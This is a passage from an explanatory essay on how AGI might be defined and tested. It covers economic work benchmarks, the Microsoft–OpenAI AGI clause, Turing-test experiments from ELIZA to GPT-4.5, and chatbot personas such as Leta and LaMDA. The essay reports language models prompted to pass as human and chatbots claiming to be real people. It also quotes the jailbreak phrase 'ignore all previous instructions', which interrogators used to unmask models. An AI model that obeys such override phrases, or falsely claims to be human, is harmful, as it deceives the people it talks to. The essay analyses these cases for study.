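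By then the best automation rate had reached 15.8%, with Claude Fable 5. Some of this increase came from better software around the models, which now gave each one up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticized its drafts. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on a Dutch news site, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in the 10 November ranking, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%). The 2.5% figure is now far out of date as evidence that AI can't do freelance work.

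The Remote Labor Index, which does not use an invented economy, also gives different results depending on whether one counts projects or dollars. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but they were worth only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the same share of projects, but Sonnet's were worth about 50% more than Grok's.

Neither benchmark can show whether a system meets the Charter's definition. Both count work as good as a human's as a success, while the Charter requires better work. If ties don't count, GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% falls to 60%. Both also leave out manual labour, teamwork and conversations with clients. In GDPval, the system gets everything it needs to know at the start, whereas part of an office job is finding out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less of this information, the models did worse.

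Epoch AI tried to get closer to a real job by testing models on work its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra fulfilled 65% of the requirements on average. That is not the same as doing 65% of the job, because someone has to find and fix the unmet requirements. Epoch then tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

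### AGI in the agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, large payments and valuable rights depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. A clause in its deal with Microsoft would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause to OpenAI's 2019 announcement of Microsoft's $1 billion investment, which said OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Until October 2025, OpenAI's board alone decided whether the company had reached AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to announce AGI early, and Microsoft had one to deny it.

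Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left its board, sued the company in California in February 2024, alleging among other things that GPT-4 was already AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew the suit in June, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and the court never ruled on the point. He sued again in a federal court in August, but that dispute has mainly been about whether OpenAI abandoned its charitable purpose. The allegation about GPT-4 would have been hard to prove under the Charter's definition, since in 2024 the model did not outperform people at most paid work.

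In December 2024 the news site The Information reported a very different definition. According to documents OpenAI had given investors, under a 2023 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. As reported, the condition required only the ability to generate the profits, though it is hard to see how anyone could prove that ability without earning a good part of the money. The figure was based on what investors were due, so it has little to do with intelligence. A narrow program that was extremely good at placing advertisements might meet the condition, and a brilliant system might fail to meet it if the company gave the system away.

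The $100 billion figure comes from a press report, and the public has seen only summaries of the companies' contract. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) instead gives the Charter's wording, slightly altered, as the definition in the clause. The contract may have used the Charter's words as the definition and the profits as the test, but the companies did not specify this in their announcements. In a joint statement in February 2026, which Willison quotes, they said only that the contractual definition had not changed.

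OpenAI announced a new agreement in October 2025 and an amended one in April 2026 (OpenAI, 2025, 2026). In these announcements, it described what reaching AGI would have changed.

| Term | Announced October 2025 | Announced April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether OpenAI has AGI | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
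| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 if that is sooner | Not mentioned |
| Selling access to OpenAI's models for use in other software | Only through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, until AGI | Through any cloud provider |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

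The 2025 agreement had already made AGI matter less to Microsoft, which would keep its licence for new models either way. The expert panel also meant that OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. But the announcement did not name the experts or explain how they would judge, so it left the panel to define AGI.

The April announcement does not contain the term AGI. It says that the revenue payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison infers from this that the clause no longer applies. The Irish Times reports that the companies scrapped it, and quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying the company gave up exclusivity "in return for certainty". OpenAI said it was winding down the transfer of research methods, except where Microsoft needs them to sell products.

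Under the terms announced in April, a declaration of AGI would not stop the payments or end Microsoft's licence. OpenAI's president could therefore suggest in September that GPT-6 Astra might be AGI without starting a dispute over billions of dollars. OpenAI has also been giving the term less prominence. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the company's new principles, published in April, as more concerned with the present than the 2018 Charter was. However, OpenAI still uses the term in *Our principles*, where it expects to need to work with "other AGI efforts" at times.

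### Ability, adoption and law

Economic definitions of AGI are often criticised for measuring society as well as the machine. Suppose a system diagnoses illnesses better than doctors do, but one country's law requires a doctor to make every diagnosis. In another country without that law, the system makes most diagnoses. If AGI depends on the work that machines actually do, the same system could count as AGI in the second country but not in the first.

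Adoption can also take a long time. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because laws, habits and procedures had to change first. This is why they test what models can do instead of counting how many firms use them. Figures on demand don't measure what models can do either. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. These findings describe what clients want to buy, which can change even when the models don't.

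The objection is strongest against definitions based on profits or company valuations. It is weaker against the Charter's definition, because a system can outperform people at a job even if nobody lets it do that job. Nilsson's test also concerns only what machines could do. Still, the Charter's definition depends partly on society, because wages help determine what counts as economically valuable.

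Defenders can reply that an economic definition is at least based on an effect people can observe. Nobody can observe general intelligence directly, but a company knows whether it still needs someone to run the payroll. For a government planning unemployment benefits, that information is more useful than puzzle scores, and the government also needs to know if adoption is slow.

This is a good reason to track paid work, but a weaker reason to define AGI by it. The most easily observed effects, such as profits and lost jobs, depend heavily on adoption and law. Measuring ability alone means returning to benchmarks, which requires agreement on which tasks to include and how to count them. Microsoft and OpenAI had strong reason to find a workable test, with billions of dollars at stake, but they eventually replaced the test with calendar dates.

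## Human-like conversation as a test of intelligence

Nils Nilsson meant his employment test to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. None of the main definitions of AGI requires this. But many people still take convincing conversation as a sign of general intelligence, and some language models have now passed a standard version of the Turing test.

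### What Turing proposed

The British mathematician Alan Turing described the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", so he replaced it with a question about a game.

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to say which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, he has the machine play against a man. Researchers today usually leave gender out and have the interrogator question a person and a machine, both of which claim to be the person.

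Turing's criterion has no fixed pass mark. If men fooled the interrogator in 40% of games, a machine would have to do so in about 40%. The often-quoted numbers come from a separate prediction. Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer with roughly a billion bits (125 megabytes) of memory would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on how well language models can imitate particular people, points out that this figure was never the criterion.

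In Turing's game, nobody sees or hears the machine, so its body doesn't matter, and the interrogator can ask about "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". His sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. Turing saw success as strong evidence of thinking, but he admitted that a machine might lose because it thought in a way quite unlike a person, so failure would prove little. A machine might also have to hide its abilities to pass as human. Turing expected it to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and in his sample the witness takes 30 seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by 100.

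### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote the scripted chatbot ELIZA in the mid-1960s, and its best-known script imitates a therapist. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explains that the program looks for keywords, splits up the sentence with a *decomposition rule* that belongs to the keyword, and builds a reply with a *reassembly rule*. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), a philosophical paper on the Turing test, gives several examples. If someone types "You don't agree with me", the program can produce a reply like this:

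1. It scans the sentence for words on its list and finds "you".
2. A decomposition rule for that word looks for "you", then any words at all, then "me". The sentence fits, so the program cuts out the middle part, "don't agree with".
3. A reassembly rule supplies a template with a gap, "Why do you think that I … you?", and the program puts the middle part in the gap.

The reply is "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" It sounds attentive, but the same rules would turn a nonsense sentence like "You don't marmalade with me" into "Why do you think that I don't marmalade with you?"

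The program also ranks its keywords, so "My father is afraid of everybody" gets a reply about the father, because "father" ranks above "everybody". If a sentence has no keyword, the program can go back to an earlier remark that contained "my". A user who typed "My boyfriend made me come here" might later see a question about whether that remark relates to the current subject. As a last resort, the program prints a stock line. These tricks suit the role of a therapist, who can keep asking questions without giving any information.

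Block reports that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to ELIZA privately. Other users also wanted privacy, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. Reactions like these gave rise to the term *ELIZA effect*, which means people's tendency to attribute understanding or feeling to a program because it converses fluently.

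People can experience the ELIZA effect while knowing that they are talking to a program. The secretary presumably knew she was typing to a machine, as did the Google engineer who concluded in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Interrogators in the Turing test instead have to judge which witness is human. But someone who easily sees understanding in a few well-placed questions will probably be easier to fool about that too.

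### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a program called Eugene Goostman was the first to pass the Turing test. The university had organised a competition at the Royal Society in London, where 30 judges held five-minute typed conversations with people and programs. According to Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014), a program would pass if judges mistook it for a human more than 30% of the time. Goostman convinced 10 of the 30 judges (33%), the minimum needed to pass.

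The organisers' threshold matches Turing's prediction that interrogators would be right at most 70% of the time, and so wrong at least 30% of the time. Two-thirds of the judges at the Royal Society were not fooled. Turing's criterion, however, would have required comparing how often the machine fooled the judges with how often a person in the same role did.

Goostman's developers, Vladimir Veselov and Eugene Demchenko, had given it the persona of a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine. This made its mistakes less suspicious, so it could do better in the test without knowing or understanding more. Not knowing who painted *Guernica* would seem a little odd in an educated adult but normal in a 13-year-old. Clumsy English might give away a program that claimed to be a Londoner, but a judge would expect it from a boy in Odessa.

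In an interview that the Russian software association RUSSOFT reposted, *Did ‘Eugene Goostman’ Pass the Turing Test?* (2014), Veselov said that the program "simply imitates a human" and was not a leap forward for artificial intelligence.

### The Jones and Bergen experiments

Eleven years later, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then at UC San Diego, published a much stronger result in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), included a longer test.

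In Jones and Bergen's test, interrogators used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time. After up to five minutes, they had to choose which one was human. The participants were 126 psychology students at the university and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. After exclusions, the researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

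The language models received one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied background such as the instructions to participants and recent news. The persona prompt added a character for the model to play, an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture and uses slang. The following figures are the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

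| System | Persona prompt? | Five-minute tests | 15-minute test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | Yes | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | – |

An interrogator who guesses at random will mistake the machine for the human half the time, so Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators do no better than chance. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators weren't just guessing. GPT-4.5 with the persona far exceeded the passing mark, as interrogators chose it over the real human in nearly three out of four games. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave, and a machine can fit that idea better than a person does.

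The 15-minute test involved another 205 people from Prolific, who could not finish early. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. Both GPT-5 and Llama passed, although the conversations had almost three times as many messages.

Results from other tests depend heavily on the format and the judges. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversation in English and Chinese, although Turing had insisted on typing so that voices would not affect the result. In English, listeners took the human speakers for human 87% of the time, the best machine 38%, and GPT-4o 26%. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, describes a French experiment in which language models from about mid-2025 did the questioning. They failed to identify 46 of 49 machines that had only minimal instructions, and every machine that had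 a detailed persona. But they called almost everyone human, including the human witness in 123 of 140 tests.

### From passing as human to general intelligence

People who treat these results as evidence of AGI rely on something like the following argument:

1. Interrogators who talk to the system and to a person can't reliably tell which is which.
2. They can ask about anything, so the system must be able to reply as a person would on any subject.
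3. People can put almost any mental task into words as a question.
4. The system can therefore do almost any mental task about as well as a person.
5. Anything that can do this is generally intelligent.

Jones and Bergen have good evidence that the opening premise holds for some models in short typed conversations. The claim that almost any task can become a question is also reasonable, and Turing chose the format for this reason. However, the fact that interrogators can ask about almost any task does not show that the system can answer. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games, while only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. When they explained their choices, they mentioned style and the flow of the conversation far more often than knowledge. Small talk provides very little evidence of whether a system can do other tasks, such as calculus.

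A conversation can fail to reveal major gaps in a system's abilities. GPT-5 passed for human in the 15-minute test, although it had earned no points for storing long-term memories in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. No interrogator could have noticed that it would not remember the conversation days later.

### Block's machine

Block disputes the final step, and his objection would apply even if the test were perfect. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

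He begins by making the test harder. Human judges may be gullible, as ELIZA's users were, so he removes them and supposes that one could define a "sensible" reply without relying on anybody's impression. A machine might also get lucky with easy questions, so his improved definition requires it to be disposed to reply sensibly to anything a person might type, whether or not anyone actually types it.

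He then imagines a machine that meets this standard without thinking, because its programmers have done all the thinking in advance. They write down and store every possible one-hour conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with it and prints the next line. After each later remark, it finds one that starts with everything said so far and prints the next line. Tim Maudlin's look-up table is a version of this machine.

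Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its replies, though the system doesn't have to work like a human brain. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians with quite different psychology were intelligent if they wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films. His argument excludes only certain processes, such as playing back stored answers.

Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but thinks its use of language is enough to show this, without any appeal to its internal workings. He compares the machine to a man who woos someone with love poetry but is only repeating what a friend whispers to him. It's not clear that this helps a judge, though, because the words on the screen would be the same whether they were the speaker's own or someone else's.

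Nobody could build the machine. With just ten sensible choices for each word, a 100-word exchange would have 10¹⁰⁰ versions, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe. As with Maudlin's table, this does not affect the argument in principle, but it limits what Block can show about real systems. A language model is far too small to store such a table, so it must construct most of its replies by some means.

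Like Maudlin, Block gives a good reason not to infer a mind from conversation. But someone who defines AGI by ability needs a different reason to reject the inference from conversation to AGI.

### A change of manner

GPT-4.5's two scores give a reason to doubt that the test measures general intelligence. Interrogators chose it as the human in 36% of games with the basic prompt and 73% with the persona prompt, which described an introverted teenager and a way of writing. The model and its goal of seeming human were the same in both cases. The extra instructions roughly doubled the score without teaching the model mathematics or making it better at planning.

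Jones and Bergen don't think that prompting undermines the passing result. They argue that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that a developer could train the same manner into the network instead of prompting for it. They add that a machine can't pass the test with simple tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with.

This is a fair defence of their claim that the model passed. The prompt arguably also brought out an ability the model already had, just as a nervous candidate may do better after someone explains the format of an exam. But the ability was to seem human. With only the basic prompt, GPT-4o scored 21%, about the same as ELIZA's 23%. A test on which a language model and a scripted chatbot score about the same can't be a good measure of how much a system can do.

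The interrogators' reasons help explain this. Some judged ELIZA human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs of a real person, so a model that knows a great deal must appear to know less. Bergen, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He adds that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves what that would take. Working that out is arguably closer to general intelligence than playing a character someone else described.

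### A harder test

Defenders of the Turing test can reply that a few minutes of small talk with an amateur is a poor version of it. Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the first line of a sonnet compares someone to a summer's day, and an examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. ELIZA could not have answered this question, but Turing's witness replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner mentions that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

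An expert with several hours could ask for much more. She could invent a card game, teach it to the witness and play a few rounds. She could ask for a plan to move a hospital ward to another building, point out that the lifts are too small for the beds, and see whether the new plan solves the problem. The next day she could ask the witness to play the card game again, without reminding it of the rules. A system that passed such an examination on any subject she chose would need broad abilities and very likely some form of lasting memory. Block's own account of ELIZA supports this, since he says the program rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do.

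There is little evidence yet on how today's models would perform in harder tests. Among participants from Prolific, Llama with the persona scored 65% in the five-minute test and 56% in the 15-minute one, while ELIZA's score fell from 27% to 17%. The extra time may have helped interrogators a little, but differences of this size could be due to chance. Participants who said they knew a lot about language models did no better than the rest. Jones and Bergen suggest running tests of an hour or more, recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying interrogators for correct answers, and letting them practise with feedback.

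Even a hard test would fail some capable systems for reasons unrelated to their ability. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or used a *jailbreak*, a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". A model that obeys reveals that it is a machine, but this is almost no evidence of whether it could plan the hospital move. An expert who knows these tricks might expose every model within a minute and learn little about what any of them can do.

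If a system did pass, its performance on the card game and the hospital plan would be the best evidence of its general ability. An examiner can set those tasks and mark the results without asking the system to pretend to be a person.

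## What a chatbot persona shows about the system behind it

A persona demonstration is a public showing of a dialogue system that speaks as a named character, and the character is the main attraction. Leta, a persona built on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, is a useful example because its maker, Alan D. Thompson, published most of the details of how he built it. Thompson, a consultant who worked with gifted children, recorded the first conversation on 8 April 2021 for an online conference on gifted education. He later made more than 60 episodes, which by his count have had over five million views.

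### How Thompson made the videos

On screen, Thompson chats with a young woman who answers him immediately. He explains in *The GPT-3 Leta video series* that he had held the conversation earlier, by text.

| Step | What Thompson did | What the viewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Placed a hidden description of Leta before the conversation | A character with a steady, confident manner |
| Text conversation | Typed questions, attached pictures and received written replies | Leta listening, and apparently looking through the camera |
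| Selection | Asked about one question in ten again | Only the answers he kept |
| Avatar | Sent the replies to Synthesia, a company whose software generated a voice and a moving face based on an actor | A woman speaking |
| Filming | Asked the questions aloud and played the clips, in a single take | A live exchange with a delighted host |

*Leta AI Series Archive* (Thompson, 2021), a public backup of the series, contains the full prompt. The prompt introduces Leta as a "brand new, powerful, human-like AI" with "the sum of all knowledge in its brain", able to answer nearly any question accurately. This description worked as an instruction because GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, and a text that opens this way is likely to continue with a confident, well-informed speaker. The prompt did not give GPT-3 any new knowledge.

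Thompson used this prompt only from Episode 37 onwards. In earlier episodes he used Emerson, a chatbot that Quickchat had built on GPT-3, and he did not know what its hidden prompt contained. When he asked in the first episode how Leta was better than ELIZA, the reply in *Leta transcripts* was "Because I'm a real person!" Neither he nor his viewers could tell whether Quickchat's instructions had encouraged this answer.

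Emerson also explains how Leta could "see". In one episode, Thompson asks how many fingers he is holding up, and Leta correctly answers three. GPT-3 could not process images, so Emerson ran a picture Thompson had sent in the chat through a separate image-recognition model.

GPT-3 generates text partly at random, so asking a question again can produce a better answer. Suppose Thompson asked 60 questions, got 48 good answers at the first attempt, and replaced six of the bad ones with good ones by asking again. Viewers would then see 54 good answers. Selection at this rate can't account for Leta's fluency, but it could halve the visible mistakes. Thompson himself calls the practice a bit of "cherry picking".

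Thompson describes his reactions on film as genuine and says he was hearing the avatar's answers for the first time. But he had presumably read them already, since he typed the original conversation. His reactions also affect how the answers come across. In the first episode, when asked about the first woman on the Moon, Leta named Valentina Tereshkova and gave the year as 1963. Tereshkova was the first woman in space, and no woman had been to the Moon, but Thompson replied that the facts were great. A viewer who trusted him would have thought the answer was correct.

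### Leta's memory and the clock question

When asked for its top three strengths, Leta listed a good memory and the ability to learn quickly among them. But GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at once, or about 1,430 words by Thompson's estimate, for the prompt and the conversation combined. When space ran out, he advised deleting the oldest exchanges but keeping the whole prompt of about 135 words. GPT-3 would then no longer have what the user had told it at the beginning, though it would still have the prompt's line about the sum of all knowledge.

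In Episode 4, Thompson tried questions from the Binet–Simon scale, an intelligence test from 1905. Beforehand, Leta estimated its IQ at around 150. One of the original questions gives a time, such as twenty past six, and asks what a clock would show if its hands swapped places (about half past four). Thompson left out the starting time. Leta replied that the time would be the same. When he repeated the question, it replied that the time would be the same but with the hands running in reverse.

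Thompson later admitted that he had phrased the question badly. This is a fair excuse, because the question has no single answer without a starting time, although a careful person would have asked for one. The system failed more clearly later in the episode, when Thompson described five astronauts and asked which of them should lead a mission to Mars. It described Komodo, Sylvester and Ursa, none of whom were among the five, and did not choose a leader. Thompson called the answer nonsense on camera and, to his credit, kept it in the video. Viewers can learn more from that answer than from the IQ estimate, because they can compare it with the question.

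### The LaMDA case

A year later, a Google engineer took a chatbot's account of itself much more seriously. After exchanging thousands of messages with LaMDA, a conversational language model that Google had not yet released, Blake Lemoine became convinced that it was sentient, or able to feel. Being sentient is different from being AGI, since a mouse can presumably feel pain but can't do most of the intellectual work that people do. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, quotes Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, who called the affair "a wake-up call" about how easily people confuse creativity, intelligence and consciousness.

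The main evidence was an interview in an internal memo, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022). Lemoine wrote in the memo that he could not yet answer the title's question definitively, which was more cautious than his later public statements. The interview was compiled from nine conversations, although it reads like one. Lemoine held four of them on 28 March 2022, and an unnamed colleague held the other five two days later. They shortened the material, rearranged some exchanges and reworded some of their own questions, which they marked as edited. They also left out digressions that they considered irrelevant to sentience.

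In the version he published, Lemoine says they never edited LaMDA's responses. The wording does seem to be unedited, but according to the memo they sometimes joined several replies into one, after prompts such as "go on". Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient* also points out that they wanted the document to be enjoyable to read. They attached the full conversations to the memo so colleagues could check what they had changed.

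Lemoine's questions are a bigger problem than the editing. LaMDA introduced itself in its opening line as an "automatic language model". Soon afterwards, Lemoine said he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA could say no only by rejecting the assumption that it was sentient. It replied that it wanted everyone to understand that it was a person. Lemoine later told it that the conversation was meant to convince more engineers of this.

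Several of LaMDA's answers fit human conversation better than they fit a computer program. It said time with friends and family brought it joy. It said it sometimes went days without talking to anyone and felt lonely, but in its next answer it said it did not experience that kind of separation. It also said its code contained variables for keeping track of its emotions. Lemoine replied that the network consisted of billions of values and nobody knew which, if any, corresponded to feelings.

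Google rejected the claim. A spokeswoman, quoted by the philosophers Curtis and Savulescu, said that LaMDA "tends to follow along with prompts and leading questions". According to 9to5Google, the company also said that some researchers were considering the long-term possibility of "sentient or general" AI, but that it made no sense to do so by treating today's chatbots as human. CNN (2022) reported that Google put Lemoine on leave in June, dismissed him in July for violating its data security policies, and called his claims "wholly unfounded".

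Google had an obvious interest in denying that its product had feelings. It also told Business Insider that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA without drawing such sweeping conclusions, but a count of opinions doesn't settle the question. The objection that Lemoine asked leading questions is stronger because it can be tested. He could have started a new conversation by saying he assumed LaMDA would like people to know that it was *not* sentient, but the interview doesn't include this check. If LaMDA had agreed just as readily, neither answer would have been much evidence about whether it was sentient.

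Curtis and Savulescu use a more philosophical argument, John Searle's Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for answering Chinese notes so well that people outside think he understands them. Curtis and Savulescu argue that LaMDA works the same way, so there is no reason to believe its statements about its feelings. Philosophers have argued about Searle's example for decades, but a similar conclusion doesn't depend on it. People talk constantly about joy and loneliness, so a model trained on their conversations will probably produce similar talk, whether or not it feels anything. When Blaise Agüera y Arcas asked LaMDA how he could be sure that it was conscious, LaMDA's answer was that he would have to take its word for it. People take one another's word for this, but they also know that they have similar brains.

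### Personas as roles

An observation in Lemoine's memo makes his own claim harder to interpret. He and his colleague found that LaMDA produced different personas, some of whose properties changed between conversations, and they wondered whether to ask about the sentience of each one separately. *Google fires software engineer Blake Lemoine* (Cabral, 2022) reports that he nevertheless told the press that LaMDA had been "incredibly consistent" for six months about what it wanted.

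*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Murray Shanahan and co-authors, 2023) suggests treating a dialogue system as something that plays characters. People can then talk about what a character believes or wants without implying that the network behind it has beliefs or desires. The paper compares the system to a performer in improvised theatre, because an ordinary actor studies one role in advance, whereas the model is never fixed on a single character. Instead, it maintains a probability distribution over the many characters consistent with the conversation so far.

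For example, in Episode 4 Thompson asked what Leta's father did, and the answer was that he taught English. Nothing earlier in the conversation had settled this, so asking again might have produced a different job, such as dentist. Once the answer was part of the text, the most likely continuations were those that fit a character whose father was a teacher. On this account, LaMDA's remark about loneliness suited the character its questioners had helped to create.

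Researchers have since looked for personas inside the networks. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues told three open models to speak as each of 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a pirate. They asked every character the same 240 questions and recorded the numbers the network computed as it replied. The characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the helpful assistant these models are trained to be by default. Consultants and reviewers were at the assistant end of this scale, and ghosts and bards were at the other.

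Lu and colleagues then changed those numbers directly while a model was replying. Normally, a model told to be a lawyer might say it was a language model that could help with legal questions. When they pushed the model slightly away from the assistant end, it was more likely to take on the role completely and stop identifying as an AI. A stronger push often produced a mystical, theatrical style. The model's answer to "Who are you?" could therefore change without further training.

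They also found that models tended to drift away from the assistant without any such push when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. Lemoine's interview is full of questions about LaMDA's own workings, and at one point LaMDA describes itself as "a glowing orb of energy". Nobody has shown that the same mechanism affected LaMDA, but the resemblance is a good reason to be wary of such interviews. When Lu and colleagues kept the models within their normal range on the scale, the models gave fewer harmful and bizarre replies and lost no ability.

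A chatbot's personas may not be entirely separate characters, though. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) broke down the internal activity of a small Google model into components that often correspond to recognisable ideas. They compared the default assistant with four personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories that the model wrote. In the middle layer they studied, the assistant shared 44 components with the personas but only 7 with the stories. A persona therefore seems to be partly the usual assistant with a new manner and new subjects added. They could also make a persona admit that it was an AI by strengthening certain components.

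They confirmed their main findings on only one other small model, and Lu and colleagues' largest model fell far short of the leading systems of 2026. Lu and colleagues also worked only in English, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) examines whether their scale is the same in other languages. Still, both sets of experiments show that researchers can change what a model says it is by adjusting a small part of its internal activity.

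### One model, two descriptions of itself

An operator could tell a language model to speak as Atlas, an AGI that can do any mental task, and in a new conversation tell the same model to speak as Pip, a simple program that knows only a garden centre's opening hours. If a user asked each persona whether it could learn to do her job, Atlas might say yes, while Pip might apologise and say it can only give opening hours. The answers would conflict even though the same network produced both, so at least one would be wrong about what the model can do.

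Nobody can tell which one from the answers alone. A statement is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is an AGI, and that a model told to speak as Atlas will say it is one 95% of the time, whether or not this is true. After Atlas says so, the probability is:

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.10

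The answer does not change the probability, and neither does a denial that a developer has trained into the model. If a company trains its assistant to say that it is only a language model and has no feelings, the assistant will say this whether or not it is true. The denial may well be correct, but users would need some other reason to believe it.

Early in its first episode, Leta says that it runs on an engine Quickchat built using OpenAI's technology. Seven minutes later, it says with equal confidence that it is a real person. The first statement is accurate, but viewers know this from Thompson's account of how he made the videos.

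A model's statements about itself could still become useful evidence if researchers checked them. They could ask a model to predict its score on each of 50 new tasks, then give it the tasks and compare. If the predictions were accurate, and stayed accurate when the model spoke as Atlas or Pip, people would have some reason to trust its predictions about similar tasks. But good tests of such self-knowledge were still scarce in March 2026, according to Burnell and colleagues.

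### What a model can't fake

A persona can be good evidence of some abilities, because certain characters are impossible to play without them. Someone who improvises a witty character has to be witty, although an actor can play a surgeon without being able to operate. Leta's prompt asked for a clever, articulate speaker, and GPT-3 could often provide one. Even before Thompson wrote that prompt, Leta had produced a haiku about procrastination with the right number of syllables. Asked what birds would be if the sky were the sea, it answered "Flying Fish". LaMDA sensibly interpreted a Zen riddle about a broken mirror as meaning that enlightenment can't be unlearned, just as the mirror can't be repaired. ELIZA's keyword rules could not have done any of this, so people who were impressed by GPT-3 and LaMDA were often responding to a real ability with language.

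The knowledge a character claims to have is much easier to fake. When Thompson asked Leta to design a bridge, Leta said it would look cool and be strong enough to hold a car. After two more questions, the bridge had become a suspension bridge made of steel and concrete. These answers work well as conversation but contain no engineering.

A persona can also affect how well a model performs. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) argues that a language model contains many possible characters but doesn't display all of them by default, and that a role prompt makes it favour those that suit the task. Google's paper on its own model, *LaMDA* (2022), describes a similar use of a few turns of sample dialogue to prepare the model for a particular purpose. Adopting a persona doubled GPT-4.5's score in the Turing test, so the effect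 can be large, at least when the task is to seem human.

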